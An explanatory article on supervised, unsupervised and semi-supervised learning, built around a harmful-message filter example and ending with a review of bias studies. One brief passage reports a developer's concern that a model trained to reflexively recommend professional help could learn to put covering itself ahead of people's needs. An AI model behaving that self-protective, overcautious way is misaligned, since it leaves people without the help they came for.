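# Supervised, Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning, and the Safety Risks of Learning from Human Labels

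## Labels, models and the three ways of learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer writes. The data consist of examples, such as photographs, sentences, medical records or moves in a game. An example may come with an answer, called its label. Supervised learning uses examples that all have labels, unsupervised learning uses examples without labels, and semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. In many applications, people supply the labels. This matters for safety because a model can reproduce its labels very well and still do harm where the labels are wrong.

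### The parts of a supervised system

Suppose a company runs a messaging service and wants a filter that sorts messages into harmful and harmless, so that it can block threats, fraud and harassment. Each message is an example. The company pays people, called labellers, to read messages and give each one a label, either "harmful" or "harmless".

The model that does the sorting is a mathematical function. It takes in the text as numbers and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the company reads as the probability that the message is harmful. The output depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. A small filter may have thousands of them and a large language model has billions. Training is the search for good parameter values. A training program runs the model on labelled messages and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs diverge from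 the labels. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

The messages used in this process form the training set. A low loss on them doesn't show that the model will work on new messages, because a program that merely stored every training message with its label could reach a loss of zero and be useless on any other message. The company needs generalisation, which means good performance on messages that played no part in training. To estimate it, the company sets aside some labelled messages before training, called the test set, and later counts how often the model's predictions match their labels. This count is a fair forecast only if the test messages resemble those the filter will receive and their labels are right. Both conditions can fail, because fraudsters change their wording and labellers make mistakes.

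### All the labels, none, or a few

*Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (2023), a survey, defines the main kinds of learning by what the program receives. In supervised learning, the program receives a set of examples, X, and their output values, Y, and must predict the output for examples outside the set. The output can be a category, as with the filter, or a quantity, such as the number of complaints a message will draw. In unsupervised learning, the program receives only X and must find structure in it.

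In the supervised case, the company has enough labellers to read all 10,000 messages. It might train its filter on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000. The program contains no definition of harm, so the filter learns what counts as harmful only from the labels. If the labellers mark politely worded fraud as harmless, the company is training the filter to do the same.

Without labels, the company can still run a clustering program, which groups similar messages together. The groups might be prize-draw adverts, delivery notices, messages in Spanish and one-word replies. One or two groups may contain much of the harmful material, but the program only numbers the groups, so somebody has to read a sample from each and decide what to do with that group. Clustering may also miss some distinctions, since a threat and a joke between friends can share nearly all their words.

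Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which part of each example serves as the answer. For example, the program might hide the last word of the message "Your account has been suspended" and train the model to predict it from the rest. This counts as unsupervised because nobody had to assign the answer, though some authors treat it as a separate category. The answers take almost no effort to produce, and there are as many of them as there are words in the data. A model trained this way has no output that means "harmful", but its parameters reflect how messages are usually worded, and later training can build on them.

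Suppose the company can pay for only 200 labels. Semi-supervised learning uses both the 200 labelled messages and the other 9,800. If a labeller marked a message as fraud and it has hundreds of near-copies among the unlabelled messages, the same label probably fits the copies. In one common method, the model guesses labels for the unlabelled messages, and the training program treats these guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if a labeller had given them. Such methods rely on the assumption that similar messages should usually get the same label, but the threat and the joke are similar messages that should get different ones.

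Some reference works use "weak supervision" as another name for semi-supervised learning. Others use it to mean training on cheap, unreliable labels. *Stochastic Generalized Adversarial Label Learning* (2019), for example, defines it as learning from large amounts of unlabelled data with "low-cost, often noisy annotation". Such labels often come from short rules that people write, and *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) gives keyword matching as a typical case. For the filter, one rule could mark every message containing "wire the money today" as harmful, and another could mark every message from a saved contact as harmless. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) sets out a formal version in which a rule may also abstain. A "label model" then combines the rules' conflicting outputs into a probability for each message,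 and the developer trains the final classifier on those probabilities.

A broader usage covers both meanings. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Weakly Supervised Learning (WeaSuL)* (2021) follows a 2018 scheme by Zhou that divides weak supervision into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate. For the filter, incomplete supervision would mean that some messages have no label, inexact supervision that a label covers a whole conversation rather than the message at fault, and inaccurate supervision that some labels are wrong. The difference between too few labels and bad labels matters a good deal for safety, because a developer can count the messages that lack a label but can't identify wrong labels just by looking at the labels.

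### The stages of training a language model

Developers train large language models with several of these methods in turn. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, describes the training sequence that leading models share: self-supervised pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, and a last stage that adjusts the model to people's preferences. For the message filter, a company can ask a language model whether a message is harmful instead of training a classifier from scratch.

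The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining as starting from random parameters. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. No workforce could label text on this scale. Claude Opus 5, which the company Anthropic released in July 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

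This stage still involves human judgement, because people wrote much of the text and the developer decides which of it to keep. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the capabilities and safety document released with the model, Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and using classification to clean and filter the data. Someone has to decide what such a classifier should remove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the composition of the pretraining data among the things the company changed to improve that model's behaviour.

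Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use directly. If a user types a suspicious message and adds "Is this message harmful?", a base model may well continue with another question or a stranger's reply, because text on the web often continues that way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior".

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model how to behave, using a prompt as the example and an entire written response as the label. For the suspicious message, a person might write that it is harmful because the sender is posing as a bank. The model still predicts the next token, but now in answers that somebody considered good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the aim as imitating ideal responses that people have written. The training data therefore directly reflects the writer's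 judgement about what to say, what to refuse and how confident to sound. Developers pay outsiders for part of their data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training data for its Claude 4 models included material from data-labelling services and paid contractors. Models also write some of the training text, and Anthropic lists synthetic text from other language models among the data for Claude Opus 5.

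After fine-tuning, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on people's preferences. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people compare them, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model then scores new answers in place of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this procedure was central to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models on instruction-following tasks. Direct preference optimisation, a variant that needs less computation, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

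At this stage, people choose between finished answers. Anthropic uses crowd workers to make these choices, to evaluate safety, and to try to make the model misbehave. If a user gives feedback through the thumbs buttons in Anthropic's products, the company may also use that chat in training.

For some tasks a program can check the result, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its score from such a check. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) states that RLHF brings a model closer to human preferences, while RLVR strengthens its reasoning by rewarding correct solutions. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who work with automatic checks often skip preference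 training and go directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They still need supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a kind of answer that the model never produces.

Automatic checks still depend on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they choose the problems, write the tests and store the reference answers. For the message filter, no program can verify that a message is harmful, so the obvious check is to compare the model's verdict with a stored label. A "verified" answer is then one that matches a labeller's earlier decision.

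Actual training runs have more steps than this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly published model, describes pretraining, a "midtraining" stage, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that developers seldom run the preference stage only once; they keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the safety policies. Even so, the labelled part is very small next to trillions of tokens of unlabelled text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe up to but not including RLVR, uses 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150 thousand pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. As in the filter trained on 200 labels, though on a vastly larger scale, most of the structure comes from unlabelled data, and a comparatively small amount of human judgement determines what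 the model does with it.

### Labels and targets

The company with the filter wants to stop messages that would hurt someone, not just to match its labellers' judgements. Whether a message would hurt someone is therefore the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. The label is a record of the target made by a person who may have had a few seconds, a page of instructions and no idea who the sender and recipient were. That person may wrongly label "I'll kill you if you eat my leftovers", sent from one flatmate to another, as harmful, and a polite request for bank details as harmless.

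Other fields have the same difficulty. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to testing machine learning in physics, describes labels that are noisy, biased, indirect or only partly informative about the true target, for instance when researchers record an observable proxy for the quantity they care about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly treats people's judgements of language models as partial observations of what makes a model's behaviour desirable.

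Writing down the intended behavior helps only to a limited extent. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct it wants from them, but warns that they may not live up to it. It is also concerned that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put covering itself ahead of people's needs in other situations too.

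Training longer on the same labels does not bring a model closer to the target, because the loss measures only agreement with the labels. If the labellers mark politely worded fraud as harmless, a filter that lets it through has a lower loss than one that stops it. If the same labellers prepared the test set, the filter that stops the fraud also gets a worse test score, even though it protects people better. The safety questions are therefore how far a model trained to match the labels will depart from what its developer wanted, and how anyone would find out when the labels are also used to measure success.

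## How a supervised model learns from labels

Most classifiers and nearly all language models learn by lowering a loss called cross-entropy. Its formula determines what a model learns from its labels, including when labellers disagree.

### One training step

Suppose the message filter has one parameter, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score z, then converts the score into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The next training message is "Pay parcel fee", which a labeller marked harmful. The weights of its three words add up to −0.85, so the filter outputs a probability of 0.30 that the message is harmful.

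The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Here it is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. A probability of 0.90 would have given a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.61, so the loss is very high when the model gives the recorded label almost no probability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the loss as a code length. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits needed to send the label to somebody who already has the model's predictions, so a label takes fewer bits when the model gave it a higher probability.

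The training program next computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew. In this filter, the gradient for each word in the message is q − y, where y is 1 for a harmful label and 0 for a harmless one. This message is labelled harmful, so the gradient is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. Because it is negative, a larger weight would lower the loss, so the program raises each of the three weights by a small fraction of 0.70. If that fraction is 0.1, each weight rises by 0.07, the prediction moves from 0.30 to about 0.35, and the loss falls from 1.20 to 1.06. The program then moves to the next message. A neural network needs a longer calculation to find the gradient, and programs usually average over a batch of examples before each update, but they adjust the parameters in the same way.

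If the labeller had marked the message harmless, the gradient would have been +0.30 and each weight would have fallen by 0.03. The calculation uses the label regardless of whether a fraudster actually sent the message.

### From the training set to future messages

Over a whole training set, the aim is to find the rule with the lowest average loss. The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the average loss of a rule h is

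L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The learner picks the h that makes L̂(h) smallest. What the company cares about is L(h), the expected loss on a new message and its label, which it cannot observe.

The chosen rule will usually do worse on new messages than on the old ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. A generalisation bound limits how misleading such luck can be. Let ℓ be 1 when a rule disagrees with the label and 0 when it agrees, so that L̂(h) and L(h) are error rates. If the learner chooses among M rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

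L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

The proof starts with a single rule fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error is at least ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). For M rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M·e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

With 8,000 labelled messages, a million candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.032, so the error rate on new messages is at most 3.2 percentage points above the training error. A thousand times as many rules would raise the term to just 3.9 points, because it depends on M only through its logarithm. With 200 messages and a million rules, however, the term is more than 20 points.

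There can also be too many candidate rules for any guarantee. Seldin's example is a program that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even day. If the candidates include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, one of them fits the training students perfectly but does no better than chance on everyone else. In theory, modern networks have the same problem. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a finite M, but for 8,000 messages the added term is more than 800, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the finite case unrealistic for neural networks, but still uses it to explain the main mechanism, which is that a class of rules generalises when it cannot fit too many unrelated patterns of labels for the size of the sample. Testing the finished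 filter on 2,000 unused messages avoids the problem because only one rule is being tested. M is then 1 and the margin is 2.7 points, however many parameters the filter has.

All of this assumes that the examples are independent and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Seldin warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on Twitter posts.

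Even when both assumptions hold, L(h) measures how often the model disagrees with future labels, not how often it is wrong. Suppose 5% of all messages are fraud that labellers wrongly mark as harmless. A filter that copies the labellers exactly has an L(h) of zero but still gets those messages wrong. More labels from the same people would shrink the square root term but not the 5% error.

### What the model learns when labellers disagree

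Suppose ten labellers read the same message, and seven mark it harmful. They may differ because some were careless or because the message is ambiguous. If the filter predicts a probability q, its average loss over the ten votes is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. In general, if a share p of the labels are "harmful", the prediction with the lowest expected cross-entropy is p.

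| Prediction | Average loss over the ten votes | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The same holds with more than two categories. Cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first is fixed and depends only on how divided the labels are. The second, the KL divergence, is zero only when the predicted distribution equals the distribution of labels. A model with enough data and flexibility therefore learns the probability of each label given the input.

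Many companies reduce the ten votes to a majority label before training. As the last column shows, the loss then keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1.0, just as it would if all ten labellers had called the message harmful. The company loses a useful warning, since it might want a person to check messages that split its labellers. It could keep this information without collecting ten votes on every message by getting one vote per message from a randomly chosen labeller. Across many messages like this one, about 70% of the labels will be "harmful", so the best prediction is again 0.7. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on single sampled labels with training on the full distribution, where both reflect the same division of opinion.

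In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on the full distribution of labellers' votes. Both kinds were built on fixed, pretrained representations. The three datasets covered inferences between sentences, politeness and hard-to-classify photographs, with averages of about 7 to 100 labellers per example. Training on the distributions reduced the KL divergence between the classifiers' predictions and the votes on all three. The paper puts the average reduction at 32%, but the figures in its results table imply reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, or about 20% on average. A closer match was expected, since only one group of classifiers was trained on the full distribution. The effect on accuracy is more informative, because accuracy could have fallen. It rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the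 sentence task and did not change significantly on the other two.

Singh and colleagues conclude that where labellers legitimately disagree, a model should learn the distribution of their labels rather than treat it as a noisy estimate of the correct target. This is convincing for politeness, which depends on how people take a remark, but less convincing for a message that claims to come from a bank, because a bank either sent it or didn't. If the model predicts 0.7 for such a message, that is the probability that a labeller would call it harmful, which could be far from the probability that it is harmful.

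### A written answer as the label

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model uses the same loss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes it as

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ the whole response that somebody wrote for it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. Every token is then a small classification problem, with the whole vocabulary as the categories and the writer's token as the label. A response of 300 tokens supplies 300 labels.

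If a writer correctly explains that a message is fraudulent but wrongly adds that banks never send text messages, training raises the probability of both statements in the same way. As with divided labellers, if three writers in ten make this mistake at the same point in the same answer, the model with the lowest loss makes it about 30% of the time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a teaching exercise based on this property, in which people play the part of the model. After a demonstration that presents New York as a former US capital, the exercise counts "New York" as the correct answer to "What is the capital of the USA?"

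The writer's skill also limits what the model can learn. According to *What Broke & Why*, a model can learn by imitation anything a person can demonstrate but nothing that a person can only judge, and it can at best equal the person it imitates. The last claim is a little too strong when there are many writers. If seven in ten get a question right and the rest make scattered mistakes, a model that has learned the distribution of their answers and always gives the most probable one will be right every time, and so do better than the average writer. Choosing the most probable answer doesn't help when most of the writers make the same mistake.

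Imitation also covers only the situations in the examples. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the writer's earlier words, but in use it continues text that it produced itself. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the method is especially vulnerable when these two kinds of text differ sharply. An expert's transcript rarely shows how to recover from a mistake that only the model would make.

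### Whether labels teach or select

Two hundred yes-or-no labels carry at most 200 bits of information, as much as 25 characters of ordinary text. That is far too little to define fraud, yet a pretrained model may become a usable fraud filter after training on them. One explanation is that the labels select something the model already learned in pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this elicitation, in which training increases the reliability of behaviour the model could already reach, and distinguishes it from creation, in which training extends what the model can reach. Knowing that a developer used supervised fine-tuning doesn't settle which one occurred.

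The case for selection is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mainly determines the form of its answers. Its supporters point to a 2023 result in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea measurable by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a pretrained model. Any training data, prompts or extra parameters count as part of the program. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.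 The shortest programs were mostly prompts containing a few examples, which change no parameters. With a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, the best score from any program was 67.6% when the model had completed the first stage of pretraining and 1.1% when its parameters were random.

Critics of the hypothesis had objected that scores keep rising as developers add fine-tuning data, which should not happen if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. Their own results partly support the critics, since the model SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of around 6 gigabytes. That figure is an upper limit because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

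Research on factual knowledge also points towards selection. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model during supervised fine-tuning made it generate more falsehoods. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of medical terms and identifier codes. It suggests that fine-tuning strengthens associations the model already weakly held, but calls this interpretation somewhat speculative.

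Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), by contrast, argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that fine-tuning does more than bring out knowledge from pretraining. They skipped pretraining and trained models from random parameters on fine-tuning data alone, using either 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers or 2.6 million programming ones. These models had no earlier knowledge to bring out, yet one with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on AIME-24, a hard mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion scored 51% on a set of competitive programming problems. Pretrained models given the same fine-tuning did 8 to 20% better. The makers of both datasets had filtered out questions resembling the test problems, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation.

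The two results are compatible because they concern very different quantities of labels. Half a kilobyte cannot contain the methods of school mathematics, so the pretrained model must have supplied them. Those methods can be learned from millions of worked solutions, and Hassid and colleagues note that developers now use as much data after pretraining as GPT-3 used in pretraining. The survey of post-training similarly concludes that the same procedure selects among existing abilities where the model already has much of the competence, and extends them where the examples contain solutions it would not otherwise reliably produce. A company with 200 labels is in the first situation, so its filter depends on a notion of harm that the model formed from unlabelled text and that the labels barely specify.

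Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its labels. For each example, they record the loss just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's average loss on test data, and add up the differences. If the filter's loss averages 0.50 on 200 new messages as they arrive and its final test loss is 0.30, the total is 40 nats, or about 58 bits. Random labels give a total near zero, because learning them does not help to predict any other label. The paper develops the measure through proofs and toy models, and its motivation is a safety problem. Before fine-tuning, a model with a hidden ability can get the same test score as a model without it. A developer may therefore record a dangerous ability as absent when someone could bring it out with little money and a small set of examples.

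## Learning without labels, and the human choices that remain

While a model learns from unlabelled data, it cannot pick up labellers' mistakes, but people still choose the data, how to turn them into numbers and what the model should predict.

### Grouping messages with k-means

K-means, a widely used clustering program, divides data into k groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. Suppose the company describes each message by its number of Spanish words and its number of words about payment. The table shows six messages and the groups the program finds from two starting positions.

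| Message | Spanish words | Payment words | Group, starting from A and D | Group, starting from A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The company sets k to 2 and uses messages A and D as the first centres. The program assigns every message to its nearest centre. Message B has a squared distance of 1² + 4² = 17 from A and 6² + 4² = 52 from D, so it joins A. C also joins A, while E and F join D. The program then moves each centre to the average of its group, (0.33, 3) and (7.67, 2), and assigns the messages again. No message changes group, so the program stops. It has separated the English messages from the Spanish ones.

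If the company starts from A and C, the program stops at a different answer, with few payment words in one group and many in the other. The usual remedy is to try many starting positions and keep the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between messages and their centres. That total is 29.3 for the language grouping and 77.3 for the payment grouping, so the company would keep the language grouping. But if it halves all the Spanish counts, which only changes the unit of measurement, the totals become 28.3 and 20.3, and it would keep the payment grouping instead. The company can't use the smallest total to choose the number of groups either, because the total falls to zero when every message has its own group.

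### Predicting the next word

Pretraining a language model also uses the cross-entropy loss, with the next word as the correct answer. For "Your account has been suspended", the training program gives the model "Your" and records the probability of "account", then gives it "Your account" and records the probability of "has", and so on. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The losses are 2.30, 1.20, 0.69 and 1.61, with an average of 1.45. Since e^1.45 is about 4.3, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it had four equally likely words to choose from.

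As with labellers who disagree, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the actual shares, in this case the share of texts that continue in each way. If nine in ten texts that mention a nurse go on to use "she", the model with the lowest loss gives "she" a probability of 0.9. The loss is the same whether the writers were describing particular nurses or repeating a stereotype.

The method also works on images. The model iGPT, which Steed and Caliskan tested for bias (see below), treats an image as one long row of pixels and predicts each pixel from those before it.

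### Comparing altered copies of an image

Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise two altered copies of one image as belonging together. In SimCLR, a well-known example, the training program makes the copies by cropping the image at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. A neural network turns each copy into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. A small additional network transforms the embeddings before the program compares them, and developers discard this network after training.

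The program measures how alike two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A common form of the loss for one copy is

−ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is its similarity to the other copy of the same image, the sum runs over that copy and the copies of other images, and τ is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching copy has a similarity of 0.8, and two other images have similarities of 0.2 and 0. The fraction is 4.95/7.45, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0 and −0.2, the loss falls to 0.24. The matching pair has moved together and the other images have moved away.

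To reach a low loss, the network has to ignore whatever the alterations change and keep whatever distinguishes one image from another. By choosing the alterations, the developer therefore decides which differences the network should ignore.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose two of the six messages are harmful. B demands a fake parcel fee, and D is a threat in Spanish. Both groupings separate B from D. Neither grouping is mistaken, since one sorts the messages by language and the other by topic. The company could also have grouped them by tone. Nobody could tell from the messages alone that the company wanted to separate harmful from harmless, even with a million more unlabelled messages.

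Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a formal version of this for a related task. They assume that each observation x, such as an image, is generated by first drawing hidden factors z, such as an object's size and brightness, and then producing x from them. The learner sees only x. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation.

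The theorem requires at least two factors that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It then guarantees infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. For example, let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and define

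u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and anyone who knows them can work out the size and brightness. The same images would therefore appear equally often whether the basic factors were size and brightness or the two mixtures. A representation that disentangles one pair of factors entangles the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help distinguish the two cases.

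The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because it covers every possible way of generating the data. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit if it has suitable inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others), but somebody still has to choose those biases. The theorem also makes the strong assumption of independence, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without it.

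Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of mostly simple, artificial images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. A developer would therefore need a way to pick out the good runs, but measuring disentanglement requires the true factors, which are labels. They tried choosing settings on one dataset with known factors and using them on another. When they used the same measure of disentanglement on both datasets, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one only 59% of the time.

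These experiments tested only one family of methods on small images, so they don't show that large models fail to learn useful concepts. A language model may well represent harm among thousands of other concepts, but the difficulty is picking it out. Methods that extract a chosen concept without labels need some other information to identify it.

### Human judgement in the data and the training task

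Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that calling much computer vision research "unsupervised" is misleading, because unlabelled data can still contain human supervision. Photographers usually put the object of interest in the middle of the frame, and people who build datasets keep such pictures. Lao's image searches for "cup" returned many cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on pictures like these learns from the photographers' choices, even without labels.

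Earlier labelling sometimes has a more direct influence. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how the makers of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, assembled their 142 million training images. They started with curated collections such as ImageNet, whose makers had organised it by category, and used a program to retrieve similar-looking images from 1.2 billion on the web. ImageNet's categories therefore influenced which images were used to train DINOv2.

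The training task also relies on assumptions. Contrastive learning works best if each image has one main object that survives cropping, which is often untrue of microscope images and medical scans. Lao points out that treating mirror images as equivalent is reasonable for most objects but harmful for road signs, because flipping a sign can reverse its meaning. He also reports that DINO-family models score worse on ImageNet after training on additional images that are less centred on single objects. Part of that drop may come from the test, since ImageNet's own pictures are centred on objects.

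Lao had a language model scan all 17,435 papers published from 2015 to 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, to see how researchers use the term. The share it classed as unsupervised or self-supervised rose from 10% in 2015 to 22% in 2021, then fell to 13% in 2025. Lao and his assistants also inspected by hand the 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title. A growing proportion of these relied on a model that somebody else had pretrained, often from a few families such as DINO and CLIP.

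Lao calls these figures "descriptive rather than causal". The manual inspection is good evidence that methods called unsupervised increasingly inherit choices made elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how much those choices affect the results. Relying on a pretrained model is also not the same as relying on human labels, because many of those models were trained without any. The argument that human judgement enters through data and tasks is based on examples like the road sign, and would be just as strong if the counts had shown the opposite.

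One objection is that every learning system involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is merely semantic. Lao accepts the premise but replies that researchers should then state their assumptions, including the source of the data, the rules for filtering it and the changes a model must ignore. He also accepts that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than human preferences. His use of "supervision" is still rather broad. Unlike a labeller, a photographer who centres a cup has made no judgement about the question a later model will have to answer. For safety, though, the broad usage draws attention to a real difficulty, which is that a company can find and correct a wrong label but has no record of the pictures that photographers decided not to take.

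### Social bias without labellers

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested whether models can learn prejudice without labels. They used iGPT and a version of SimCLR, both trained on ImageNet without its labels, and adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people associate two ideas. To test for a link between gender and careers, they computed embeddings for pictures of men, women, workplaces and families. They then measured whether the embeddings of men were closer to those of workplaces, relative to families, than the embeddings of women were. Finally, they shuffled the pictures of people between the two groups to see how often chance would produce as large a difference.

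In 8 of 15 tests, at least one of the models had the same bias that psychologists had found in people. Both models associated men with careers and women with family, and Black people with weapons and White people with tools. One of the eight biases was a harmless preference for flowers over insects. The loose threshold for a positive result allowed a false positive about one time in ten, so about 3 of the 30 combinations of model and test should have been positive by chance, but at least 13 were. The seven tests without a positive result all used fewer than ten pictures per group, so they are weak evidence of fairness.

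In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) applied the same kind of test to 11 models that shared an architecture and training images but had different training tasks. With a stricter threshold, they found no biases in a model trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, and between 8 and 12 in the contrastive models. They suggest that contrastive training strengthens accidental resemblances between pictures.

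However, a network with random parameters, which had learned nothing, also produced many positive results. Sirotkin and colleagues took 13 of these and scrambled the pixels in the pictures of the groups being compared, leaving only the overall mix of brightness and colour. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. The pictures of pleasant things and of people with light skin were brighter than the pictures they were compared with. Both studies used the same test pictures, so some of the biases that Steed and Caliskan found may come from those pictures. The pictures explain the differences between training tasks less convincingly, because every model received the same ones.

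A newer study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025), compared 131 versions of CLIP, which learns by contrastive training to match images with their captions. People wrote most of these captions for websites, not as labels for a model. Across 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and the architecture made little difference. This is compatible with Sirotkin and colleagues' result, since they held the data fixed and varied the task. The two studies disagree more about performance. Ghate and colleagues found that better-performing models were often more biased, while Sirotkin and colleagues found no direct link between bias and accuracy.

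In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked in the data for the source of the bias. They used automatic classifiers to estimate the gender and ethnicity of people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. People classified as Middle Eastern appeared in images with crime-related words in their captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and people classified as Black about one and a half times as often.

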